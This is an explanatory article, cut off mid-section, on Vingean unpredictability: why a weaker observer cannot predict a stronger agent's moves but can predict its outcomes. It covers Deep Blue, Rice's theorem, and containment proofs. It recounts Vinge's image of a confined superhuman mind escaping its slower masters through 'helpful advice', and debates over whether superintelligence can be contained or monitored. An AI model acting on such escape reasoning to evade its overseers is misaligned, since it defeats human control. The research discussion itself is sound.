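# Vingean unpredictability of agents that direct their own reasoning

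## What Vingean unpredictability means

Vingean unpredictability is the difficulty of predicting the exact actions of an agent more capable than oneself. An agent is anything, such as a person or a chess program, that chooses actions to bring about some state of affairs, which is its goal. The observer is whoever tries to predict the agent, such as a rival, a designer, an overseer, or the same agent at an earlier time. A modest chess player watching a world champion cannot predict the next move but can predict with fair confidence who will win. Most of the theory is based on this contrast between an action-level prediction, which specifies the particular steps an agent takes, and an outcome-level prediction, which specifies only the state of affairs it brings about.

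The term is named after Vernor Vinge, a mathematics professor and science-fiction writer best known for the idea of the technological singularity (Locus, *Vernor Vinge (1944-2024)*, 2024). Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on artificial intelligence with support from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, later recast Vinge's thought as a claim about prediction. The underlying worry predates both men's work on it. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) opens with a 1960 quotation from the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who expected learning machines to develop strategies at a pace that would baffle their programmers.

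### The story Vinge could not write

Vinge ran into the problem while writing fiction. *Analog* published his story "Bookworm, Run!" in March 1966, and he thought the important sequel would be about the first human with amplified intelligence. He never wrote it, but he once tried something similar, and the editor John Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge recalled this in his 1987 collection *True Names and Other Dangers*, in a passage that the wiki entry *Vinge's Law* reproduces.

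Vinge drew a partly practical lesson, that authors should keep superhuman characters offstage or show them as children, in disguise, or (his own addition) after they have gone senile. Yudkowsky later compressed this into a rule he named Vinge's Law, which says that a character cannot be much smarter than the author, because the author would have to be that smart to know how the character would think. Authors can get around this a little by planting the means of a solution chapters in advance, choosing only puzzles the character can solve, or decreeing that a clever-looking plan works. Someone who wants to know what a real superior mind will do can't use any of these tricks.

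Vinge saw that the difficulty reached beyond fiction. His straightforward extrapolations of technology failed at the point where minds greater than human ones appear. In Lightspeed's interview *Vernor Vinge*, he said that, as far as he remembered, he first used the word "singularity" for this at a conference on artificial intelligence in 1982. He compared it to a black hole, from which only a few kinds of information can come out. He granted that ordinary inventions also have surprising consequences, but said people can understand them afterwards. He said Mark Twain, brought forward to the twenty-first century, would catch up in a day or two, but no amount of explaining would enable a goldfish to do so.

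Vinge (1993) presented the idea in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. He expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He described the singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality ...". He thought science-fiction writers had been the first to feel it, as an opaque wall across the future that had once seemed millions of years away and now seemed close.

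Vinge did not treat the wall as hiding everything behind it. To show in the same essay that nobody could keep a superhuman mind locked up, he asked readers to imagine being confined to a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly. Over the years, he argued, the prisoner could surely devise some "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom. He was predicting an outcome for a mind that outpaces its observers, and he did not need to specify the advice to do so. But he called mere speed only "weak superhumanity", since a dog's mind running very fast for a thousand years might still never reach a human insight, and he found it hard to say what a mind of a different quality would be like.

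By 1998 Vinge's wording was milder still. In a debate on the Extropians mailing list (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), he claimed only that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than earlier ones, and said he enjoyed speculating about the result. The economist Robin Hanson had hoped for a definite thesis to test, and complained that little was left except the expectation of big changes.

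Hal Finney made the more useful contribution to that debate. He responded to the common argument that trying to understand a posthuman mind is hopeless because we would be to it as insects are to us, by looking at how insects actually fare around people. A butterfly's instincts amount to a crude model of the world in which large animals are possible threats, and that model works well enough against humans, some of whom do try to catch butterflies. Lice and cockroaches thrive alongside people without understanding anything people think. An observer might therefore predict a far superior mind at the coarse level of the observer's own concepts. But the analogy is imperfect, because natural selection had a very long time to fit insects' instincts to large animals, and an observer who faces a new kind of mind for the first time has had no such preparation.

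### Three claims that people run together

In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky placed Vinge in a school he called the Event Horizon and distinguished its core claim from a strong claim. The core claim is that smarter-than-human minds will make the future far stranger than most science fiction. The strong claim is that knowing what a superhuman intelligence would do requires being at least that smart, so the future after its arrival is "absolutely unpredictable". Vinge's 1982 remark fits the strong claim, though his 1998 message fits the core claim better.

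The strong version packs several ideas into one sentence, and they need separate names.

The event horizon thesis, in its extreme form, holds that nothing can be known in advance about what a smarter mind will bring about. The usual argument, set out in LessWrong's *Event Horizon Thesis*, is that anyone who could always predict what a superintelligence would do would also be a superintelligence. Nobody now alive is one, so nobody can always predict what it would do. People tend to conclude from this that nobody can ever predict it, but that doesn't follow, because an observer who cannot predict everything may still predict a good deal.

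Vinge's Principle is the narrower claim that, in a domain too complicated for perfect play, a less capable agent cannot predict the exact actions of a more capable one. The restriction to complicated domains comes from *Vinge's Principle*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site where much of this vocabulary took shape. The principle covers only exact actions, not how the game ends. A weak chess player facing former world champion Garry Kasparov can still guess that Kasparov will not leave himself open to checkmate on the next move.

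Vingean uncertainty means being less sure of an agent's next action but more sure of the final outcome, because one believes the agent to be more capable. This contradicts the event horizon thesis, since greater ability cannot be a reason for total ignorance if an observer's confidence in the outcome rises with it. The entry on Vingean uncertainty at LessWrong, a discussion site on reasoning and AI, explicitly rejects the idea that observers are helpless before a smarter mind. Vinge's Principle, by contrast, is compatible with either view of outcomes, so someone can accept it and still know nothing about what the agent will bring about. An observer needs further knowledge, above all of the agent's goal, to reach Vingean uncertainty.

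Yudkowsky argued for this combination in posts from 2008. *Expected Creative Surprises* (24 October) distinguishes a strong player from a random number generator, whose moves may be just as hard to guess but which does not win. A companion post, *Belief in Intelligence*, considers what a weak player means by calling Kasparov better than a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Asked to guess either man's next move, the weak player can only choose the move that looks best to him, so he gives the same answer for both. But because he believes Kasparov is better, he assigns more probability to final positions that are wins for Kasparov and less to draws and losses. A run of defeats would count against this belief, so calling someone more intelligent is a testable statement, even for a person who cannot follow the other's reasoning.

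### Deep Blue and the drive to the airport

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in a chess match in 1997, played better than its programmers could. They could not have predicted its move in every position unaided, because they could then have made the same moves themselves and played as well as it did. Building a superhuman player meant giving up the ability to intuit its moves, but the programmers still understood how it chose them. They knew that it would try to win and would steer the game towards positions it ranked highly, so they could predict the consequences of its moves better than the moves themselves.

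In Yudkowsky's other example, a visitor to an unfamiliar city accepts a lift to the airport from a friend who lives there. The visitor can't predict which way the friend will go at each junction, but was confident before getting in that they would reach the airport, and would not have accepted the lift otherwise.

This forecast is unusual because the passenger can predict the end of the journey without predicting the middle. Yudkowsky observes that to predict the positions of the planets precisely, one starts from where they are and runs a model forward step by step. Some simple processes allow a shortcut. If a coin shows heads now and turns over once a minute, it will show heads after a hundred minutes because a hundred is even. But the same shortcut also gives the face at any earlier minute. The passenger doesn't even need to know the starting point, since a friend who lived across town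 would make quite different turns and arrive at the same place.

The passenger does need to know that the friend driving wants them to make the flight, plans well enough to manage the trip, and knows the city. The prediction is only as reliable as these beliefs. If an equally skilled driver had another destination in mind, their turns would be just as hard to predict, but they would not end up at the airport.

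The friend is better informed than the passenger but no cleverer, and a street map would remove much of the mystery. The drive therefore shows that a destination can be easier to predict than the route, but it is not evidence about minds of unequal ability. Deep Blue's programmers, by contrast, had the equivalent of a map because they had written the program, yet they still could not predict its moves.

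### Logical uncertainty and rich domains

The programmers lacked the result of a calculation. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from facts one already has, and it remains until someone does the computation. It differs from not knowing how a die will land or where a street leads, because resolving it requires no further observation of the world. A reader commenting on Arbital's entry asks whether a person could predict every move by working through Deep Blue's program on paper. In principle a person could, though the commenter concedes that it would take an unfeasible amount of time. Vinge's Principle therefore concerns observers with limited time and no machine to do the calculating for them. It would not apply to a logically omniscient reasoner, one who saw every consequence of its knowledge at once.

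The principle also depends on whether the domain is rich, meaning that the observer does not know the best play. Richness is therefore relative to the observer. Noughts and crosses may be rich for a child but not for an adult who has learned perfect play, since no opponent can do better than that. Chess is rich for every human being.

Alignment Forum's *Rich domain* adds a second condition, that the known workings of the domain should not let the observer easily rule out some event or some way of reaching a goal. The chessboard alone does not meet this stricter standard. LessWrong's *Logical game* contrasts "logical" chess, in which the rules are unbreakable laws and nothing exists outside the board, with chess as people actually play it. A real opponent can also distract the other player, offer a bribe or switch the pieces while nobody is looking, and Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains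 are rich* lists more such moves. The stricter sense matters for working out what an agent could possibly do, but the looser sense is enough for Vinge's Principle, because human players cannot find perfect moves even when everybody keeps to the rules.

### Agents that direct their own reasoning

So far the observer has been guessing what an agent will do. Agents also differ in how they decide what to do, so the observer can try to guess that too.

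A noughts and crosses program might examine every possible continuation in a fixed order and then pick a move. Someone who has read the program knows which position it will examine first, which it will examine five-hundredth and when it will stop, but not what the results will be. Most problems are too large to search completely. Frank notes in *Rational partial state-graph search* that a program with time to search only some of the possibilities must decide which ones to search and how to get useful information from an unfinished search.

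An agent can settle those matters by a rule fixed in advance, or it can settle them as it goes. In self-directed reasoning, the agent does the latter, using earlier results to choose which computation to run next and when to stop. A chess player does this when she sees that a promising sacrifice fails on the third move and goes back to a quiet line she had barely considered. An observer who could not foresee that result cannot foresee what she will consider next or how long she will think. Researchers use the term metareasoning for deciding which computations to perform before acting.

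The agent is in a similar position to an observer when it tries to predict its own later reasoning. If it already knew what another minute of thought would reveal, it would not need that minute. When deciding whether to keep thinking, it must therefore judge how useful more thought would be without yet knowing the result.

This raises several questions. One is whether predicting every move requires equal skill, or whether there are ways round the argument. Another is why an outcome can be foreseeable when the steps towards it are not, and how this differs from randomness. A third is how much harder an agent becomes to predict when it chooses its own computations, and whether an observer can at least foresee how much thinking it will do. It is also unclear whether longer reasoning makes results steadier or more erratic, though researchers have begun to measure this in today's AI systems. Finally,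 the passenger relies on the friend's good intentions, but an overseer may have to decide whether to let an agent act without being able to list its actions beforehand, and perhaps without being sure what it is trying to achieve.

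## Why predicting every move would require matching the agent's skill

The case for Vinge's Principle is an argument about copying, which the example of Deep Blue's programmers has already introduced. A weak chess player who could foresee a champion's every move could play as well as the champion. Arbital puts the argument in a single sentence. In full, it runs as follows:

1. In every situation the observer might face, she can predict exactly what the agent would do there.
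2. Each prediction arrives in time for her to use it.
3. She can perform the same actions as the agent.
4. Therefore she can do as well as the agent, by doing whatever she predicts it would do.
5. Therefore the agent is not more capable than she is.

An observer who could predict an agent's every move exactly, and who had the time and ability to act on those predictions, could perform as well as the agent. Vinge's Principle is the contrapositive. If the agent is more capable, the observer must lack the exact predictions, the time, or the ability. Anyone can move a chess piece, so an observer who has enough time but plays worse than the agent must lack the predictions.

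The predictions have to cover the situations the observer herself would face. Someone who has memorised one of the champion's old games can recite every move, but she will not know what to play once her own opponent replies differently.

The argument also holds only if choosing what to do is the hard part of the task. A tennis spectator may foresee a serve into the far corner and still be unable to hit one, and an economist who correctly predicts a central bank's next decision can't set the interest rate. Their inability to match the player or the bank isn't evidence that they predict badly.

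A weak player who knew what moves a champion would make could copy them without understanding why they were good. The argument therefore holds even if a lesser mind could predict what a greater one will do without following its reasons, because the prediction alone would let it copy those actions.

### Yampolskiy's proof by contradiction

Yampolskiy turned the copying argument into a proof about superintelligence in 2019. He defines unpredictability as people's inability to predict "precisely and consistently" which specific actions an intelligent system will take to achieve its objectives, even if they know its final goals. He assumes for contradiction that a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. That person "can make the same decisions as the superintelligence" and is therefore as smart as it is. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person,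 so the assumption must be false.

The step from predicting decisions to making them assumes that the prediction comes in time and that the person can act on it, but those conditions are easy to add. The step from making the same decisions to being equally smart is weaker. Someone who reads chess moves off a computer screen makes the same decisions as the computer, but hardly anyone would say she is as good at chess. One could count her and the computer together, and the pair would then match the superintelligence. That wouldn't contradict the definition, which compares a superintelligence with a person who doesn't have a powerful computer. The proof therefore works only for people who predict with their unaided minds.

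The definition also assumes that the system is smarter. The proof does not show whether any actual system meets that definition, or at which tasks.

The proof rules out accurately predicting every decision. It doesn't show which decisions will surprise people, or how many will. Yampolskiy accepts this, and says that people may still predict such a system better than chance. He also exempts very simple systems. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) gives the example of a fixed noughts and crosses program, which people can check from its source code and know to be safe. With these limits, the proof is equivalent to the copying argument and holds under the same conditions.

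### Working the program out by hand

A person can get around the copying argument by working through the agent's program on paper, as Alan Turing did with Turochamp. He and David Champernowne devised this chess program in 1948, but it was too complex for the computers of the day. In 1952 Turing used it to play a game against the computer scientist Alick Glennie, following its rules by hand. Each move took him up to half an hour, and the program lost in 29 moves.

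When programmers recreated Turochamp for a conference in 2012, their version did not reproduce the recorded game. Turing had departed from the rules on the first move by advancing a pawn two squares, probably because that looked obviously better, although the rules gave a higher score to advancing it one square. The game shows that people can simulate a program by hand, but that even its designer may be slow at it and make mistakes. It is not a counterexample to Vinge's Principle, because Turochamp played at about the level Turing claimed for himself.

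When a person tries to predict a strong program's moves, her slowness matters more than her errors. Suppose the program examines a million positions before each move, and she needs one minute per position. She would have to work without sleep for almost two years to predict a single move.

Saying that one chess player is stronger than another assumes some limit on time or effort. Chess is a finite game, so with unlimited time and patience a beginner could examine every possible continuation and play perfectly, and nobody would be better than anybody else. The reader who raised hand simulation on Arbital's page also suggested that if people can do everything a computer does, only more slowly, then perhaps Deep Blue was never better than people at chess, just faster. That comparison needs a time limit too, as does Vinge's Principle, and it is only fair to hold the predictor to the same limit.

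### Running a copy first

In practice an observer would use a computer rather than paper. If she has the agent's program, she can run a copy of it and see what the copy does before the agent acts. The forecast will be exact if the copy matches the agent in everything that affects its choice.

To predict every move by running a copy of the agent, an observer must give the copy the same program and the same memory, since an agent that learned something yesterday may act differently today. If the agent makes random choices, the copy must make the same ones. Programmers can often arrange this by reusing the seed, the starting number from which a program generates its random numbers. If the randomness comes from a physical source outside the program, the copy can show only what the agent might do and how likely each action is. A chess program that searches until its clock runs out will examine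 fewer positions on a slower machine and may choose a different move, so an observer copying an agent with a time limit must match the number of steps rather than the number of seconds.

Matching the inputs is usually the hardest part. In *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, Krumm and Müller (2021) imagine trying to predict what a cook named John Smith, who knows thousands of dishes, will make for breakfast. The predictors assume that physics is deterministic and that a computer can simulate it. In the evening they scan John's whole apartment, including his brain, and run the simulation forward. This can work because John stays home all night, but a phone call from outside would give him an input that the scan had missed. A chess opponent's replies also come from outside. A copy of a chess program can therefore predict the program's next move, but to forecast the whole game the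 observer would also need to copy the opponent or try every possible reply.

John's predictors don't know how long their simulation of him will take. They have a forecast only if it finishes before breakfast, because after that it merely reproduces a decision he has already made. To predict an agent with a copy, an observer has to start the copy earlier or run it on faster hardware. Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, imagines a computer that simulates a person's brain faster than the brain itself works and presents her with her decision before she has reached it. The computer still carries out all the steps, so a copy can forecast an agent's decision without reducing the reasoning needed to reach it.

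Krumm and Müller conjecture that any machine able to reproduce the output of every program must, for most programs, simulate them step by step in some form. They could not prove this, and they found that the simplest version is false. Their counterexample is a program that calculates an enormous prime number, discards it and outputs nothing. A machine built to recognise this program can give the correct empty output at once. Adding parts that never do anything turns the program into infinitely many different ones with the same shortcut. Krumm and Müller then made the weaker claim that step-by-step simulation is unavoidable for a sufficiently varied set of programs, but left open what "sufficiently varied" should mean. So the idea that predicting a mind exactly requires recreating it is natural but unproven.

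The copying argument still holds. An observer with a fast enough copy of the agent can play as well as the agent, as the argument implies, but only by using the copy, and her play without it is no better than before.

The copy can also be a hazard. In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Peter Kuhn and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite the good regulator theorem of 1970, by which anything that controls a system subject to random disturbances must share that system's structure. They infer that people might need to predict a machine that controls an AI system as much as the system itself. How far the theorem applies to AI is debatable, and they say that this needs more discussion. An exact copy is a hazard whether or not the theorem applies, because it will do whatever the agent would have done, including any harm, unless the observer can run it somewhere its actions have no effect.

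### Predictions that are only partly right

A weak player can often predict a champion's move, for example when only one legal move gets the king out of check. The copying argument requires only that the weak player's predictions be wrong often enough, and badly enough, to explain why she gets worse results.

One can put a number on this. Suppose that the agent beats a certain opponent in 90 per cent of games, that the observer at her best wins 10 per cent, and that there are no draws. She now tries to copy the agent by making, at each turn, the move she thinks it would make. A right guess costs her nothing. A wrong guess lowers the chance of winning that the agent would have if it took over the game from there, and *c* is the most that one wrong guess can lower it. Since she can't do better than her best, her wrong guesses must cost her at least 80 percentage points between them. This gives

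average number of wrong guesses per game ≥ (0.9 − 0.1) / *c*.

A single mistake per game may account for the whole difference if one bad guess can lose 80 points. If no guess can lose more than 10, she must make at least eight mistakes per game on average, but she could still be right about the other thirty-two moves in a game of forty. She can also make any number of harmless mistakes, such as expecting one of two equally good moves and seeing the other.

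A forecaster can also give odds instead of predicting a single move. Her forecasts are well calibrated if the agent makes about 30 per cent of the moves to which she gives a 30 per cent chance, and likewise for other probabilities. This is consistent with Vinge's Principle, because odds often don't let her copy the agent's play. If she correctly gives three moves an equal chance, she still doesn't know which one to play.

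Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum try to rule out more than this by looking at how an agent predicts itself. They assume that no intelligent system can know the result of its own deliberation for certain before going through it. Suppose a fairly simple procedure could establish with certainty whether an AI system's behaviour would stay within safe bounds. A sufficiently intelligent system could run the procedure on itself and learn where its deliberation would lead without deliberating. That contradicts the assumption, so they conclude that no such procedure exists.

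Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that the argument does not apply to probabilistic predictions. People routinely predict their own decisions with high probability. For example, someone can be fairly sure, without thinking it over, that they won't have ice cream for dinner. They also acknowledge that designers might build a system that cannot run the procedure on itself, or find a procedure that is more complicated than the system but not itself intelligent, but doubt that either is practical.

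Their starting assumption is also too strong to support a conclusion about safe bounds. If a chess program picks every move from a list of legal ones, anyone who has read its code knows that its next move will be legal without knowing which move it will choose. The program could also derive this about itself. So even if a mind can't foresee exactly what it will decide, it may still be able to foresee something about the decision.

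### When "smarter" is not a single ranking

One might also object that capability isn't a single scale. The same commenter on Arbital observed that the Go program AlphaGo trained on many more games than a person could play in a lifetime. It learns less from each game than a human player does, but it gets better results. Even results don't always produce a ranking, since player A can regularly beat B, who regularly beats C, who regularly beats A.

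The copying argument doesn't need a general ranking. It needs one task, one way of scoring the results, and one limit on time and tools. If the agent scores higher than the observer under those conditions, she can't predict its choices at that task without making mistakes that would lower her score if she acted on her predictions. This conclusion holds only for that task. A system that far surpasses people at mathematics and is clumsy at bargaining may produce unpredictable proofs, but it doesn't follow that its offers are unpredictable too.

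Some choices also don't depend on skill. Lloyd recalls that he used to study the menu at the same restaurant in Santa Fe at length, feeling that anything was possible, and then order the half plate of chile rellenos. His wife always knew what he would order because she knew his habits, so she didn't need to simulate his deliberation. Knowing an agent's habits helps less in a rich domain, where a strong agent has to adapt its actions to each new situation.

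### What the theory of computation adds

Several writers have tried to support this claim more firmly with mathematical results about what computers can't do. The best known concerns the halting problem, the task of determining from a program and its input whether the program will eventually stop. Turing showed that no general procedure gets the answer right in every case.

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in the early 1950s, extends this to other kinds of behaviour. If some programs behave in a way that has a certain property and others don't, no general procedure can determine, for every program, whether it has that property. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces the standard proof, which shows that such a procedure would solve the halting problem. To find out whether program A stops, one writes a new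 program that runs A and then, only if A stops, does something that has the property. If A never stops, the new program never does anything. (The proof assumes that a program which never does anything lacks the property; if it has the property, one swaps the two cases.) Checking the new program for the property would therefore show whether A stops, and no procedure can do that for every A.

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues take the property to be harming people and conclude that total containment of a superintelligence is impossible in principle. In the early version (2016), they argue that nobody could guarantee success even if people could write perfectly reliable control strategies as a computer program.

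*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), published by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, objects that Rice's theorem is about procedures that must work for every program, whereas engineers want to know about one program at a time. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that people build reliable calculators even though no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will behave like one.

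Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They assume that a superintelligence might run arbitrary programs in its work, so predicting it would require predicting all of them. CSER answers that designers could build it not to run them, and that a system has little reason to do so when it could run programs likely to finish and help with its task. This is a good reply to a claim of impossibility, but it doesn't show that anyone knows how to build such a system. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that language models with added memory can already carry out any computation, and they put the burden of proof on the designers. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that no method can check an arbitrary AI model. They suggest building systems only from operations that designers have already proved safe, with a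 guarantee that the system always stops.

Whoever is right about containment, these theorems don't support Vinge's Principle, because they have nothing to do with relative skill. The halting problem has no general solution, however skilled the solver, and the program that defeats a solver can be very stupid. The theorems also leave room for many correct predictions. As *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) points out, any algorithm for the halting problem must fail on infinitely many cases, but it may still be right about others. For one particular agent in a finite number of situations, a correct table of its actions always exists. The observer doesn't know what is in the table, but Rice's theorem has no bearing on that.

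### Time limits and shortcuts

Real agents have to decide in a limited time. Lloyd shows that if silence at the deadline counts as a "no", a computer can always work out the decision by running the decision process until the deadline, so the remaining question is how long the prediction takes.

The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, shows that computers can solve more problems if they have sufficiently more time. For example, a computer can solve some problems in about *n*² steps but not in about *n* steps, where *n* is the length of the input. So some computations can't be replaced by much faster ones.

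Lloyd applies the same reasoning to decisions. Suppose a general predictor could work out, within a time limit *T*, what any decision-maker would decide within *T*. Somebody could then build a decision-maker that runs the predictor on itself and does the opposite of what it predicts. This decision-maker would also finish within *T*, and the predictor would be wrong about it. Any general predictor must therefore sometimes take longer than the decision-maker it is predicting.

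Lloyd's proof shows that a method which works for every decision-maker must be slow for some of them. It doesn't establish his further claim that anyone who wants to know a decision in advance must put in at least as much effort as the person making it. His wife, for example, predicted his lunch without that much effort.

For a single agent the theorem shows even less. For any agent modelled as a Turing machine, the idealised computer used in these proofs, there is an equivalent machine that uses more kinds of symbols and does a long computation in roughly a tenth of the steps. Real shortcuts exist too. A chess program can skip lines of play that couldn't affect its choice and still arrive at the same move as a program that examines everything to the same depth. An observer who used this method could predict the slower program's moves before it had finished searching.

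An observer who finds a way to get the program's moves sooner can play them herself, so she is at least as capable as the program, as Vinge's Principle requires. If no such shortcut exists, she has to do all the agent's work to predict it. Because the copying argument holds in either case, the theorems of computation matter much less here than they first appear to. Yampolskiy supports unpredictability by citing Rice's theorem and Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, that the only way to learn what some complex programs do is to run them. Krumm and Müller report that it isn't clear how many functions meet the formal definition of irreducibility, but the argument that a weak player can't foresee a champion's moves doesn't depend on the answer.

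### Unpredictable without being more capable

The copying argument shows that a more capable agent must sometimes surprise the observer, but an agent can also surprise her without being more capable. A grandmaster can't predict a beginner's blunders, and if he could, copying them would make him play worse.

Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* treats this difficulty more broadly, calling an agent cognitively uncontainable if people can't think of all the options it might use. Superior intelligence is the classic cause, but an agent less competent than people overall can also be uncontainable if it searches possibilities that they handle badly or never consider. The article suggests that most anecdotes about AI programs doing surprising things are about agents of this second kind. Yampolskiy proposes, as a rule of thumb, that an observer's surprise should be proportional to the gap in intelligence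 between her and the agent. Such cases count against that rule, and they make an unexpected trick weaker evidence of a superior mind than a continuing run of results that people can't match.

An agent is strongly cognitively uncontainable when it also knows facts that people don't, so that they wouldn't recognise its plan as good even if they saw it beforehand. Arbital's example is someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. He might think of bringing in cold water from a river, and would certainly understand the idea if somebody suggested it. A drawing of an air conditioner would mean nothing to him because he wouldn't know the physics that makes it work, although he could build one if he had complete instructions and the right parts. This is a failure to evaluate a plan, whereas Vinge's Principle concerns a failure to foresee one.

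### The version that survives

The strongest defensible form of Vinge's Principle applies to tasks in which the difficulty lies in choosing what to do, under a fixed limit on time and tools. An observer who can't match the agent's results within that limit also can't predict without mistakes, within the same limit, what it would do in the situations she faces. Those mistakes must worsen her results by at least the difference between hers and the agent's. This is nearly true by definition, so it needs no theorem about computation and applies to human experts as well as machines. She can still be right about most of the moves, give accurate odds on the rest, and get exact forecasts from a copy of the agent if she has more time or a faster computer. The principle also doesn't limit how well she can predict who will win.

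## Why the outcome can stay predictable when the moves do not

Yudkowsky's thought experiment about a player called RandomBlue shows that an observer facing a stronger chess player can forecast the winner more reliably than the moves, because she doesn't have to base her forecast of the winner on forecasts of the moves.

### RandomBlue

Suppose an observer gives every legal move a probability before each of Deep Blue's moves, and her probabilities are well calibrated. Good calibration is easy to achieve, because even a player who knows nothing can give each of twenty legal moves 5 per cent, and exactly one in twenty will happen. RandomBlue is an imaginary opponent that picks its moves at random, using the observer's probabilities. If she thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that Deep Blue will move its knight, RandomBlue moves its knight 30 per cent of the time.

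On every turn she has the same expectations about Deep Blue's move as about RandomBlue's, but she expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue. RandomBlue has no chess knowledge beyond hers and uses it less well. She would always play the move she thought best, while RandomBlue plays it only some of the time and occasionally plays a move she rightly considered terrible.

A position with only two legal moves, A and B, shows how this is possible. One move wins and the other loses. The observer can't work out which one wins, but she gives A a 60 per cent chance and is sure that Deep Blue can work it out. She therefore expects Deep Blue to play A with probability 0.6, but she is certain that it will win. RandomBlue also plays A with probability 0.6, but it chooses at random, regardless of which move wins, so its chance of winning is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. If the observer had to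 choose, she would play A and win with probability 0.6.

If Deep Blue chooses B, the observer learns that B was the winning move. If RandomBlue chooses B, she learns nothing about the position, and RandomBlue's chance of winning falls from 52 to 40 per cent. In a real game, an unexpected move by Deep Blue should worry her even more than the move she expected. If she thought A would give Deep Blue a small advantage, B probably gives it a larger one, because Deep Blue compared the two and chose B.

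The observer's 60 per cent expresses logical uncertainty, since chess has no hidden information and she lacks only the calculation. If she could do it, she would give the winning move 100 per cent. RandomBlue, using her new probabilities, would then always play that move, as Deep Blue does, and the two would no longer differ. In a card game, by contrast, a similar difference could arise because one player has seen a card that the observer hasn't.

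The same reasoning applies to a whole game. A reasoner with unlimited computing power could multiply the move probabilities along every possible line of play, then add up the results for the lines that end in a win. Using the same move probabilities for both players would give them the same chance of winning. The observer can't do this enormous sum, so she bases her forecast of the winner on Deep Blue's record and her knowledge that it searches for winning moves. If she could do the sum, she would find that her move probabilities implied far too many blunders for a player with that record. She would then have to shift them towards stronger moves, but she doesn't know which moves those are.

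### Taking the best of many options

A simple model shows how much easier it can be to predict the result of an agent's choice than the choice itself. An agent has *n* options, each with a value drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The agent knows all the values and takes the best option. The observer knows only *n* and how the values are drawn.

The best of *n* values is below some number *x* only if all *n* values are below it, which has probability *xⁿ*, so the expected result is *n*/(*n* + 1). The standard deviation, which measures how far the result typically falls from that expectation, is the square root of *n*/((*n* + 1)²(*n* + 2)). The observer needs log₂ *n* bits of information, or roughly that many answers to yes-or-no questions, to name the option the agent takes.

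| Options | Expected result | Standard deviation | Bits needed to name the option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.289 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.083 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 6.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 10.0 |

As the number of options rises from ten to a thousand, the observer's chance of guessing the agent's choice falls from one in ten to one in a thousand, but her forecast of the result becomes about eighty times more precise. This is the simplest form of Vingean uncertainty. RandomBlue's counterpart in this example would choose an option at random, because the observer thinks the agent is equally likely to choose any of them. Its choice would be just as hard to guess, but its result would average 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.289, however many options it had.

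Some of this precision comes from the upper limit of 1. Suppose instead that values average 1 but have no upper limit, and that higher values are exponentially rarer. The expected best value then rises from 2.9 with ten options to 7.5 with a thousand, while the standard deviation stays at about 1.3. With more options, the observer can be more confident that the agent will exceed any particular target, but can't predict how well it will do any more precisely. Chess has an upper limit, since nothing is better than a win. Forecasting how much money a brilliant investor will make is more like the case with no limit.

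### Why the best value is steadier than the best option

The agent in this model knows every value exactly. Real agents make errors, but small errors affect the choice much more than the result.

If two judges score the same options and never differ by more than *e* on any option, their top scores can't differ by more than *e* either. If one judge's top score is *M*, the other judge must give that same option at least *M* − *e*, so his own top score is at least *M* − *e*. The same argument works with the judges exchanged. In symbols, if |*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*)| ≤ *e* for every option *x*, then |max *f* − max *g*| ≤ *e*.

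But the judges may still choose completely different options. If one scores A at 0.900 and B at 0.899, and the other reverses those scores, they prefer different options even though they differ by only 0.001 on each. With a thousand nearly equal options, a tiny disagreement could shift the choice to any of them. The shift would lose little value, since an agent whose scores are within *e* of the true values always picks an option within 2*e* of the best.

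Chess positions often have several nearly equal moves. Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, reason that if five moves are about equally good, a human player should choose each roughly 20 per cent of the time. When one move stands out, people are more likely to find it. Regan (2026), in *Chess Research and Public Interests*, adds that chess programs often switch to a different best move as they search further ahead. An observer therefore tends to be worst at predicting a strong player's move when several are nearly equal, and guessing the wrong one of these hardly affects her forecast of the result.

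A weak player's scores aren't within a small *e* of a champion's. She may think that giving up the queen is a disaster when it wins by force. But underrating a move like that can only make her underestimate how well the champion will do. If she knows one plan that works and trusts the champion to find something at least as good, she can set a minimum for the result. Similarly, a passenger who knows a forty-minute route to the airport can expect a friend who knows the city well to take no more than forty minutes, and less if the friend knows a shortcut. This limit fails if the passenger's route is slower than she believes.

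### What chess ratings and chess moves show

Chess players have numerical ratings, which allow a comparison between forecasts of results and forecasts of moves. A player's Elo rating rises with wins and falls with losses. When two players' ratings differ by *d* points, the stronger player's expected score, counting a draw as half a point, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

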